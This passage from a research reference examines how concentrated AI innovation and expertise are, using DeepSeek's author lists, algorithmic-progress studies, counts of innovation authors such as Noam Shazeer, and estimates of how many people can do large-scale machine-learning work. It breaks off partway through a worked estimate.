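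Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose employers and universities they could trace, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 49 had spent time at an American one. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 authors, with similar results. Of the 271 authors with traceable careers, 145 had stayed at Chinese institutions throughout.

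Zegart and Johnston dispute the idea that DeepSeek's researchers were inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the authors OpenAI listed for o1. Among 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers, the median was 501, although comparing DeepSeek's most regular authors with everyone on OpenAI's list is hardly fair. The averages differ much more, at about 1,000 for DeepSeek and 4,403 for OpenAI, because a few people on OpenAI's list have very high citation counts. DeepSeek therefore came close to o1 with far fewer highly cited researchers.

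These figures are rough. Zegart and Johnston took them from OpenAlex, a public research catalogue, and the current employers they found for DeepSeek authors include a children's hospital and a drug company, so the catalogue may have confused some authors with other people of the same name. Citations are also a poor guide to experience with large training runs, because that work often produces no papers.

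Even if the figures are right, they don't show that DeepSeek could have succeeded without its best people. Its R1 paper named 18 core contributors out of 194, and four of those 18 had been the only core contributors to an earlier DeepSeek paper. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that no single group is indispensable, since a largely separate group could match OpenAI's result. But each such success may still depend on a small group of its own.

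### Waiting for chips, software and data

An idea can also go unused for years because nobody has the equipment to make it work. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy investigated this by rebuilding a network that LeCun and colleagues had described in 1989, an early practical use of backpropagation that read handwritten digits from postcodes. Training its roughly 9,760 parameters on 7,291 small images took three days on a workstation of the time and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

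The original made 102 mistakes on 2,007 test images. Karpathy couldn't find the original dataset, so he made a close substitute from a later collection of digits, and his version made 82 mistakes. He then added modern methods one after another, before testing the effect of a larger dataset:

| Version of the network | Mistakes on the test images |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's reproduction | 82 |
| A modern loss function, which changes how training scores errors | 87 |
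| The AdamW optimizer as well | 72 |
| Randomly shifted images and more passes through the data as well | 43 |
| Dropout, a simpler activation function and still more passes as well | 32 |
| The 1989 methods with about seven times as much data | 60 |
| All the modern methods with the larger dataset | 24 |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one part. Karpathy attributed most of the last improvement in methods to dropout, because changing the activation function alone had little effect. The difference between 82 and 87 mistakes is too small to mean much.

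The modern methods cut mistakes by about 60 percent without making the finished network slower, but they would have lengthened training in 1989 from three days to almost twelve. After that, Karpathy began to run out of ideas that helped. A small Transformer for images did no better, and many other inventions of those 33 years matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that the basic approach had barely changed and that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

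His results also show that ideas matter. With the original data, better methods removed 50 mistakes, while seven times as much data removed 22. Dropout dates from 2012 and AdamW from 2017, but a patient researcher could have run both on a 1989 workstation, so something other than hardware delayed them.

But hardware also limits how many ideas people can try. Karpathy's laptop could complete nearly 2,900 training runs in the three days that one took in 1989. A researcher who can test an idea in 90 seconds may find dropout by trying things that nobody would have spent twelve days on. Faster chips make such discoveries easier for everyone at once, which would also help explain why several groups often have the same idea at the same time.

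In a follow-up post, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy extended his argument to AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012. He thought LeCun would easily have recognised its design in 1989. Karpathy gave most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, built larger hard drives and wrote the software for programming graphics chips. Others built the image search and the online labour market that helped researchers assemble and label ImageNet, the dataset AlexNet was trained on. In his account, the three researchers who built AlexNet did the "final assembly". He called the many small improvements behind the network the "dark matter" of progress, because they rarely appear in histories of invention.

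Work by Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory supports him. In 2011 they had already won image-recognition contests with a similar network running on graphics chips. This required a detailed understanding of how the chips worked, which few researchers had. Engineers elsewhere have since written software packages that handle most of this, so students can now use the chips without needing most of that knowledge.

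### What an earlier idea is worth

An idea can't work until the necessary hardware and data exist, but people determine how soon after that it arrives. Nvidia released CUDA, its software for programming graphics chips, in 2007, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. AlexNet used chips that went on sale in late 2010. A better or luckier group might have produced the same network up to two years earlier, and perhaps a smaller version before that. No group could have easily done so in 2002, which helps explain why Karpathy struggled to name any one thing that would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years.

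A two-year delay would still slow progress considerably. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halves three times in two years. At that rate, if losing a group set the field's methods back by two years, laboratories would need eight times as much computing power to get the same results until they caught up.

If a leading group were lost, whether other researchers caught up would depend on how ideas build on one another. Suppose five ideas each take six months longer to develop. The field ends up six months behind if researchers can pursue them all at once, but two and a half years behind if each idea has to wait for the previous one. Reasoning models needed capable language models, which relied on the Transformer, so at least some delays would accumulate. But researchers at Google introduced the Transformer and OpenAI released GPT-3 and o1, so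 losing either group alone would not have directly delayed every step.

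## How concentrated the authorship of major innovations has been

Knowing which company produced the Transformer or GPT-3 isn't enough to tell how many people were behind it. Measuring how concentrated authorship has been also requires deciding which innovations to include and how much weight to give each. Counting the Transformer the same as a 5 percent improvement will make progress look more widely shared than weighting each innovation by its effect would.

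### Which innovations produced the gains

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to measure these effects in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, changing one component of a small Transformer at a time and measuring the effect on its compute efficiency. Most changes made less than a 1.5-fold difference. Better optimizers and normalization helped more, but each gave less than a twofold gain.

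They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. With every tested improvement included, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and one further design change raised the total to about 76-fold, far below Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold.

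Model size explains most of the gap. Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger model. A Transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017 was less efficient than the modern one, but the difference in efficiency hardly changed with size.

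A second innovation also became more valuable as models grew. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data, but the rule gave too little to data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers corrected it with a model called Chinchilla and showed that model size and training data should grow in proportion. The mistake had little effect on small models and a greater effect on large ones.

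The team extended these trends to the computing power of leading models in 2023. According to its abstract, the paper's 2026 ICML conference version accounts for a 6,930-fold gain. Innovations whose benefit grows with scale supply close to 90 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a combined gain can be divided into shares. If a tenfold gain and a hundredfold gain combine into a thousandfold gain, the first supplies a third of it and the second two thirds.

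A later version of the paper lowers the total gain to 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6, or about 72, 16 and 12 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total fell by half between versions, which shows how much it depends on extending a trend from tiny models to enormous ones. The shares are steadier, since the two main innovations still supplied most of the gain when the team varied the measured difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends by 25 percent in either direction.

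If these shares are right, two papers with 30 authors between them introduced the changes behind 88 percent of the measured gain. But other people also contributed to that gain. At the computing power of 2017, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold. The advantage grew with computing power, so much of the later increase came from people who paid for, built and ran larger clusters.

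### The dispute over what the experiments leave out

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws heavily on these experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), but thinks the usual picture of algorithmic progress is confused. He accepts that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction made a large difference. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method other than the Transformer have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year. He puts other progress in separate categories, including better data, methods for handling long inputs, and software tuned to particular chips. Some advances, such as training models to reason at length, are hard to express as efficiency gains.

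Byrnes also noticed that the version of the MIT results he read seemed to explain all of Ho and colleagues' estimate, even though it left out the methods for handling long inputs. Those methods presumably helped too, so he concluded that some of the paper's other numbers must be slightly wrong.

One of the paper's authors replied that both studies cover only 2012 to 2023. The team considers later work on optimizers, long inputs and reinforcement learning important, but outside the period it set out to explain. This answers the complaint about recent methods but doesn't fully resolve the puzzle, because one of the methods Byrnes had in mind dates from 2019. The lower total in the later version helps more, since it leaves a 6.5-fold gap between the two estimates. Gundlach's team suggests that better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in its own trends could explain that gap.

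The dispute matters for authorship because different people do each kind of work. Byrnes uses the example of nanochat, a recent program that trains a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, software optimizations for 2.5 and better data for 8. He considers these numbers plausible but didn't measure them. If they are even roughly right, people who collect and filter text have contributed at least as much as people who design networks, but lists of famous methods rarely include their work.

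Laboratories may also make many gains that outsiders never see. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. Amodei guessed that together they cut the computing power needed by a factor of four each year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. For example, when a company moves to a bigger cluster, its chips might drop from 60 to 40 percent of their full speed. If its engineers get them back to 60 percent, that is a 1.5-fold improvement, but it only restores the company's earlier efficiency.

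Byrnes admits that he has never trained a large language model and that Amodei knows far more about the subject. The engineers in this example did necessary work that a list of breakthroughs leaves out, whoever is right about the total.

### Which companies the main ideas came from

The most useful list of innovations with named authors is a dataset from researchers at Epoch AI. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced each method in a published survey of large language models to the paper that first introduced it. They then checked which methods the developers of the ten largest publicly documented models had used. Their cut-off was June 2023, and they excluded GPT-4 and two other models because too little was known about how they were built.

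The result was 26 innovations from 23 papers. Google was responsible for 14, OpenAI for 5 and Meta for 3, with DeepMind counted separately from Google. Across the ten models, developers used Google's innovations 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times.

Publishing more did not lead to more innovations of this kind. The same study's publication data contain 14,550 papers from Microsoft and 163 from OpenAI, which averaged 31 publishing authors a year. Yet Microsoft is not among the four companies with the most-used innovations.

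These figures don't measure universities' contributions, because Cottier and colleagues set out to compare companies and excluded methods that came only from academics, such as Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on. They also left out methods whose origin they couldn't establish, such as weight decay, which dates back to at least 1943. They describe their choices as somewhat arbitrary and urge particular caution with this part of their results.

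*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods that developers used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose parameters anyone can download. It includes work from universities as well as companies, and attributes 29 of the methods to industry and 7 to academia. The academic methods include AdamW and FlashAttention, which is a faster way for chips to carry out one of the Transformer's main operations.

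### A count of the people

Neither study counts individual authors, so the count below was made for this reference from the author lists in the two bibliographies. It adds later methods to Cottier and colleagues' list if they meet Barnett's criterion, which is that the developers of Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 used them in pre-training. It leaves out five of Barnett's sources (the reports on Llama 3 and three DeepSeek models, and a large study of training data) because their long author lists don't show who devised the method in question. The bibliographies also cut a few other lists short, so the true number of people is slightly higher and some repeat authors may be missing.

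| List | Papers | People | On two or more papers | On three or more | Most papers by one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | 23 | 144 | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| The same list without the GPT-3 paper | 22 | 125 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Barnett, without the five long reports | 31 | 201 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Both lists together, without the five long reports | 50 | 304 | 36 | 12 | 6 |

On the combined list, 268 of the 304 people (88 percent) appear only once, which looks like evidence against a small, dominant group. On Cottier and colleagues' list alone, the tenth of authors who appear most often hold 23 percent of the credits, and the Gini coefficient is only 0.16.

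But these statistics cover only people with at least one credit. More than 13,000 people published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2023. If a field of 13,000 included the 144 authors and everyone else had no credits, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.99.

The repeat authors also appear on a large share of the papers. Noam Shazeer is on six of the 23 and Quoc Le is on four. They share one, so at least one of them is on nine papers, or 39 percent. Tom Brown, Dario Amodei, Jeffrey Wu, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford are on three each. At least one of these eight people is on 14 of the 23 papers.

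Chance alone would almost never produce this much repetition. The 23 papers contain 49 matches, where a match is the same person appearing on two different papers, so someone with three papers accounts for three matches. There are 13,978 pairs of author places on different papers. If each place were filled at random from a pool of 10,000 equally likely people, the expected number of matches would be 13,978 ÷ 10,000, or about 1.4.

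Talent is only one possible reason for the difference. Of the 49 matches, 24 involve people on the GPT-3 paper, many of whom also worked together on other papers. Another 21 come from Shazeer and Le. Someone who joins a productive team will be credited on its papers, whether or not they would have done equally well elsewhere.

Cottier and colleagues count prompting as a major innovation and credit it to the GPT-3 paper, but they thought some readers would dispute including it. Without that paper, the number of people with three or more credits falls from eight to two, Shazeer and Le.

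Crediting a single method to a different paper can also move several people up the list. Cottier and colleagues attribute pre-normalization, a way of placing normalization layers in a Transformer, to Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli. Another group of researchers had instead cited GPT-2 and a Google model called BERT. If the credit went to the GPT-2 paper, Radford, Wu, Child and Amodei would each have four papers instead of three, and Ilya Sutskever would have three instead of two.

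The leaders are different on Barnett's list. Mohammad Shoeybi, Jared Casper and Bryan Catanzaro, who worked together at Nvidia on training models across many chips, have the most papers, with three each. Shazeer has two. Barnett includes many methods for running large clusters, while Cottier and colleagues concentrate on the design and training of models, so the leading names depend on which kind of work counts as innovation. The proportion of authors who appear more than once is similar on both lists, at 8 percent on Barnett's and 12.5 percent on Cottier and colleagues'.

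### Noam Shazeer's papers

Shazeer is the clearest case of one person contributing repeatedly. His six papers on the combined list date from 2017 to 2020:

| Year | Contribution | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sparsely gated mixture of experts, which uses only some parts of a network for each token | 7 |
| 2017 | The Transformer | 8 |
| 2018 | A Transformer that only predicts the next token, the basic form of most later language models | 7 |
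| 2018 | Adafactor, an optimizer that needs less memory | 2 |
| 2019 | Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs when it generates text | 1 |
| 2020 | SwiGLU, a change to the calculation inside each layer | 1 |

Some papers introduced several of the methods that Cottier and colleagues list separately. As a result, Shazeer wrote or co-wrote the papers that introduced 9 of their 26 innovations, all of them among Google's 14.

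He ranks first even when each paper counts as one credit split equally among its authors, so his record isn't simply a result of joining large teams. He has 2.9 credits on Cottier and colleagues' list, where Auli is next with 0.7. On the combined list, the second-highest total is 1.0, which belongs to Joel Lamy-Poirier for one paper he wrote alone. Splitting credit this way raises the top tenth's share on the first list from 23 to 37 percent, which makes authorship look more concentrated even though people on large teams receive much less credit.

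Weighting papers by their effects gives a different result. Of Shazeer's 2.9 credits, 2.5 come from the three papers with one or two authors, including SwiGLU, which made only a small difference in the MIT ablations. The Transformer gives him an eighth of a credit. If we instead divide up the gain in the later version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, each of the Transformer's eight authors gets 9 percent of the total, and each of the 22 Chinchilla authors gets about 0.7 percent. Shazeer would then have roughly the same share as his seven Transformer co-authors, six of whom appear nowhere else on the combined list.

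Other researchers had to develop several of Shazeer's ideas further. According to Byrnes, multi-query attention made long inputs practical but worsened results, and later methods recovered most of the loss. Llama 3 uses one of these, grouped-query attention. DeepSeek's researchers developed their own form of mixture of experts. Shazeer is unusual in having started lines of work that were still useful years later, but the final versions have many other authors.

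All six papers also came from Google, where he had strong colleagues and plenty of chips. His record shows that one person can contribute to many major innovations, but we can't tell from it how much of this was due to ability, luck, or working at Google at the right time.

### Authorship in the wider field

Conference papers provide a much larger sample, though most never lead to a major innovation. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) covers 87,137 papers from 11 conferences between 2014 and 2023. In 2023, more than 250 people each had at least five papers at NeurIPS, and one person published over 80 papers across the 11 conferences.

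At CVPR, the leading conference on computer vision, about 1 percent of authors were on more than half of the papers in 2023. These authors didn't necessarily do most of the work, because each paper can have many authors. Suppose ten professors each supervise ten papers, and every paper also has four student authors who publish nothing else. The professors are 2.4 percent of the 410 authors and appear on all 100 papers, but they have only 20 percent of the credit if each paper's authors share it equally.

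*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides credit this way for computer-science papers on the preprint server arXiv. In 2025, about 2,500 of roughly 309,000 authors had more than four papers' worth of credit. Based on the study's figures, this 0.8 percent of authors had about 11 percent of all credit. This share is large, but far smaller than one would expect from the CVPR figure.

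This top group also changes quickly. Only 558 of its members, or 22 percent, had been above the same threshold in 2021. Another 1,712 had published less that year, and 242 had not posted a computer-science paper on arXiv at all. More than half of all authors active in 2021 posted none in 2025, though some of them may still do research and publish elsewhere or work for companies that keep it private.

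At the same time, output is becoming less equal. Authors who published in both years increased their average credit by 41 percent. When Li and colleagues grouped these authors by how much they had published from 2018 to 2020, inequality had risen within every group. Among the 5 percent who had most often been first author, the average number of first-author papers rose by about a third while the median stayed at two. A minority of established authors therefore increased their output more than others with similar records did. Li and colleagues suggest unequal access to AI tools and computing power as possible reasons, but they don't establish the cause.

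Conference rules affect these figures too. IJCAI, another large AI conference, limits each author to eight submissions, and Azad and Banu found that prolific authors contributed to less than 3 percent of its papers in recent years. The limit can't have changed how talented researchers are, so part of the concentration at other conferences comes from authors being free to put their names on many papers.

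Which researchers count as leading also depends on the measure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified leading AI researchers in the United States from papers published between 2010 and 2021. It combined the 100 most published, the 100 most cited and the 100 with the highest h-index, which rises when a researcher has many well-cited papers. The three lists contained 217 different people, so at most 83 were on more than one list.

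As of September 2022, 62 percent of those 217 people were at ten elite universities and top companies. About 74 percent had held university positions while publishing, but the most-cited researchers were more likely than the others to work in companies. Most of the 217 were in the later stages of their careers or retired. A ranking based on more than a decade of papers favours people who have had time to publish them, and can leave out a young researcher with one very important idea.

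Authorship at AI conferences became more concentrated in large technology firms and top universities after 2012, when AlexNet made deep learning popular. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each type of institution would have published at AI conferences without the rise of deep learning. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated, and universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

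Ahmed and Wahed attribute this partly to unequal access to computing power. They analyzed the papers' wording and found that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did, which supports their explanation. But firms were also hiring professors and had valuable private data, so the effect of computing power is hard to isolate. The comparison also assumes that AI conferences would otherwise have followed the same trends as the rest of computer science.

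These results are for institutions, and a few institutions can employ many people. Google's 14 innovations, for example, involved dozens of authors. But if most of the necessary chips are at a few institutions, people who work there will have more chances to produce a second or third innovation, and their names will recur even if equally able people work elsewhere.

### Hindsight, unequal work and secrecy

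Both lists of innovations start from successful models and work backwards, so they leave out anyone whose good idea developers never tried at scale. They may also exaggerate how much better the winning ideas were. Gundlach's team found very little published work on how best to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers. With similar effort, the LSTM might have done better. Similarly, researchers long considered a simple optimizer called SGD inferior to Adam for training Transformers, but a later study found only a very small gap between them with the right settings.

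Barnett notes that developers tend to cite work from their own organisation, which also affects the record of who made major innovations. He lists 17 methods for DeepSeek-V3, 5 of which DeepSeek itself developed. Some of these 5 may be real improvements that competitors will adopt, while others may be no better than methods developed elsewhere.

Dividing credit equally also hides differences between co-authors. The paper by Gundlach's team has seven authors, so an equal split would give each 14 percent of the credit. According to its statement of contributions, however, Gundlach designed and ran the experiments and was mainly responsible for the writing. Another author collected the innovations to study, and four contributed advice, figure design and editing. The error could be much larger for the GPT-3 paper, which has 31 authors.

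The public record has also become less complete. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers at top AI conferences with funding from large technology companies fell from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022. The drop is small, and companies may have posted more of their work as preprints instead. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a longer decline at five conferences, where the share of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen by 2024. The paper suggests that the remaining industry papers may mostly be academic in character or describe work that no longer gives the company an advantage.

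Google DeepMind's publication policy is a more direct sign of secrecy. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes a Financial Times report, based on seven current and former scientists, that the company had restricted publication to protect its lead. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

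Shazeer's six papers all appeared before this change. If someone at a leading laboratory has had a similar run of ideas since, outsiders may know about one or two of them, or none. Authorship could be more concentrated today than in 2017, or much less concentrated, and we can't tell which from published papers alone.

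## How many people can do large-scale machine-learning research

Author lists show who made an innovation, but not who else could have made it. Losing a handful of leading researchers could slow the field for years if only a few hundred other people can do the same work, but would probably matter much less if tens of thousands can. Published estimates of the world's "AI talent" range from fewer than 1,000 people to more than 700,000.

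### Why the early counts disagreed

In 2017 Element AI, a Montreal start-up that sold AI services to other companies, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could create machine-learning systems. Journalists and recruiters repeated the number without knowing where it came from. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, Element AI later explained that it had only searched for people who had been active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years, so it missed engineers who built such systems but didn't go to conferences.

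In February 2018 the company instead searched LinkedIn for people who had earned a doctorate since 2015, mentioned terms such as "deep learning" or "computer vision" in their profiles, and knew the right programming tools. It found about 22,000. When it accepted doctorates from any year, the total rose to as many as 90,000.

The Chinese internet company Tencent and a recruitment site had published a much larger estimate in December 2017. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent* gives the total as about 300,000 people, a third of them at universities. Tencent also thought that fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of AI research. An article quoted on Slashdot pointed out that Tencent gave little detail about how it had reached its figures.

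A year later the search company Diffbot counted 720,325 people with machine-learning skills, 221,592 of them in the United States. Its software read CVs, staff biographies, university directories, news articles, research papers and pages on the code-sharing site GitHub, in several languages. Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise* explains that the count included people without doctorates and practitioners who could write machine-learning code. Diffbot's total was more than twice Tencent's, even though it excluded the rest of AI.

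| Estimate | People | Who it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, 2017 | Fewer than 1,000 | People able to steer AI research |
| Element AI, 2018 | About 5,000 | People publishing and presenting leading research |
| Element AI, 2017 | Fewer than 10,000 | People active at academic AI conferences in the past seven years |
| Element AI, 2018 | About 22,000 | People with a doctorate since 2015 and AI skills on LinkedIn |
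| Element AI, 2018 | At most 90,000 | The same, with a doctorate from any year |
| Tencent, 2017 | 200,000 to 300,000 | Researchers and industry practitioners |
| Diffbot, 2018 | 720,325 | Anyone whose public record suggested machine-learning skills |

These estimates don't really contradict one another, because they use different definitions. A programmer who has used a machine-learning library belongs in Diffbot's count but in none of Element AI's. Commercial interests may have affected the choice of definition, though. Element AI's services were more attractive to customers who thought they couldn't hire their own experts, while Diffbot was advertising a database that, according to Diffbot (2018), had an entry for each of the 720,000 people.

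Counts based on self-descriptions can also grow faster than the number of skilled people. VentureBeat (2019) reported that the number of self-described AI professionals in Element AI's LinkedIn search rose by 66 percent in a year, from 22,000 to more than 36,000. The number of people publishing at leading AI conferences rose by only 19 percent. Some of the increase on LinkedIn probably came from people who had only updated their profiles.

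### Published researchers

Conference papers are better evidence, because other researchers have at least checked the work. Element AI found that 22,400 people published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018. In 2023, more than 13,000 people published at NeurIPS alone.

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2022. If the number of authors grew in proportion to the number of papers, between 13,000 and 26,000 people published there in 2025. The NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) lists 21,921 technical reviewers, many of whom were presumably also authors.

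Element AI counted 22,400 people who published at the 21 main conferences in one year. NeurIPS accepted 3.7 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If all 21 conferences grew at that rate, about 83,000 people now publish at them each year (22,400 × 3.7). This estimate may be too high, because NeurIPS probably grew faster than conferences on older subjects such as robotics.

A wider definition gives a much larger number. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people from the research, datasets and models they have produced. The report lists about 523,000 "top AI authors and inventors" in the 21 countries it covers, including 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany.

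China isn't one of the 21, which is a serious omission. According to the US Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025, 42 percent of NeurIPS authors worked for American employers in 2022 and 28 percent for Chinese ones. If China also has two-thirds as many authors and inventors as the United States, it would add about 147,000 people and bring the total to roughly 670,000.

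But calling a group this large "top" is generous. Its main specialisations include healthcare and bioinformatics, and someone who trained a good model to read X-rays may know little about training a language model on thousands of chips. The AI Index is therefore better evidence of how many people might move into large-scale research than of how many can do it now.

### People who have worked at frontier laboratories

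Total staff numbers at the leading laboratories set a rough upper limit on how many people there could have frontier experience. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) gives LinkedIn's employee counts from August 2025: about 6,500 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 3,000 for xAI and 2,000 for Anthropic. These counts are more than a year old and cover all employees, including lawyers and salespeople. For Meta, LinkedIn gave only a company-wide total of 70,000.

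To find the researchers among them, Schons and colleagues asked three language models to read the LinkedIn profiles and pick out people who could design and build complex machine-learning systems. The models disagreed a good deal:

| Laboratory | Staff on LinkedIn | Accepted by Claude Sonnet 4 | Accepted by GPT-5 mini | Accepted by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6,500 | 1,285 | 1,330 | 1,803 |
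| OpenAI | 6,500 | 397 | 454 | 845 |
| xAI | 3,000 | 69 | 84 | 223 |
| Cohere | 831 | 85 | 112 | 136 |
| Mistral AI | 440 | 61 | 73 | 100 |

Google DeepMind appears to have about three times as many researchers as OpenAI, although the two have the same total staff. Part of this difference may be real, but Google DeepMind has long encouraged its researchers to publish, and people with papers to list are easier to recognise as researchers from their profiles than people whose best work is secret.

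The team's only data for Anthropic came from keyword searches, which matched 76 to 276 people, depending on how strict the search was. The same searches matched 2,100 to 8,800 people at Meta, which employs many machine-learning engineers who work on adverts and recommendations rather than leading models.

Contributor lists show more closely who worked on a particular model. The best figure for a Chinese laboratory comes from DeepSeek, whose seven papers together list 356 authors. This is only a rough guide to how many people at DeepSeek have experience with large training runs.

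### The search through three million consultancy employees

Schons and colleagues collected the laboratory figures mainly to check their method. They wanted to find out whether IT consultancies, which employ millions of people, had machine-learning researchers who could help with AI safety work. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning consulting. LinkedIn listed 3,269,000 employees at these companies.

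The team was looking for people who could build and train a model such as GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written description of a method into working code, and find out why training had gone wrong. This requires much more skill than using existing models, but much less than frontier experience.

Two reviewers independently read 585 LinkedIn profiles from consultancies, AI laboratories and small AI-safety organisations and marked each person as an expert or not. Of these people, 153 qualified as experts. The team then used the profiles to test automated ways to identify experts.

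Three of the methods were keyword searches that required a term such as "machine learning". One also looked for phrases such as "research scientist" or "interpretability", another rejected profiles with words such as "customer", "certificate" or "Udemy" (which sells online courses), and the third did both. The other three methods were the language models in the table above. The team instructed them to accept people who had built networks or training algorithms and to reject people who mainly adapted existing models. The team ran them on about 250,000 profiles.

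The six methods often gave different answers, and several could make the same mistake about the same person. The team therefore combined them with a probit model rather than a simple vote, which would have treated the methods as independent. The model assumes that each method gives every person a hidden score and accepts anyone whose score passes a threshold. The team used the 585 profiles to estimate how often each method was wrong and how strongly the hidden scores were correlated. It could then calculate how likely an expert, or a non-expert, was to get any particular pattern of six answers.

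To turn this into the chance that a given employee was an expert, the team also needed a prior, an estimate of how common experts are before looking at anyone's profile. The team assumed that experts made up an average of 10 percent of staff at companies with fewer than 100 employees, 5 percent at those with 100 to 1,000, 1 percent at those with 1,000 to 10,000, and 0.1 percent at larger ones.

These assumptions matter a great deal because the method is much less reliable where experts are rare. On the 585 test profiles, the combined method accepted 79 percent of the experts and 7.4 percent of everyone else. At a consultancy with 100,000 employees, 100 of them experts, it would accept 79 experts and about 7,400 other people, so only about one accepted person in 95 would be an expert. At a small company where 10 percent of staff are experts, 54 percent of the people accepted would be experts.

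For some companies, the team couldn't obtain individual profiles because the company was too large, or the profiles it had didn't match the company's size. In these cases it created artificial employees whose keyword results matched the company's totals and ran them through the same model. After comparing the two approaches at companies where it could use both, it halved the results from the artificial employees. It repeated the whole calculation 1,000 times with resampled data to see how much the answer varied.

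The median estimate was 1,121 experts, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80 percent interval of 252 to 3,165. Of the 403 companies, 81 accounted for 79 percent of the experts, and the method found none at 126. Experts made up 2.6 percent of staff at companies with fewer than 100 people and far less than one percent at the largest companies, although much of this difference came from the priors.

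The results for AI laboratories show how wrong the method can be. It estimated that Anthropic had 9 experts among its 2,000 employees, which Schons and colleagues call implausibly low. They blame priors meant for consultancies and the lack of individual profiles. But the method also gave a median of only 96 for OpenAI, where the team did have individual profiles and every language model had accepted at least 397 people. The assumption that only 1 percent of staff at a company of that size are experts seems to have made the estimate much lower. The total of 1,121 is also wrong if the team assumed too many or too few experts at consultancies.

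The team also tested companies directly. It approached 97, more than half of which were not among the 403, and invited eight to a paid three-day trial. Each had to extend an existing codebase with a method for making a model forget selected knowledge. Three companies scored above 90 percent, and two more did well enough for a conditional recommendation. These eight had volunteered and passed a screening, so their results are weak evidence about the average consultancy. Even the most capable companies preferred someone else to set the research direction.

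Consultancies therefore seem to have some people who can carry out difficult machine-learning work, but not many, and even fewer who would choose the questions. By this estimate, the three million technology workers add fewer experts than the number of people Claude Sonnet 4 accepted at Google DeepMind alone.

### A worked estimate

We can combine these figures into a rough estimate of how many people have worked on training runs with thousands of chips, starting with the number of organisations that do such runs. The recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thought about a dozen Chinese companies could still sustain heavy investment in pre-training. A similar number elsewhere is plausible, given five well-known laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), several other large technology companies, and start-ups such as Mistral and Reflection. That gives a middle value of 25 organisations.

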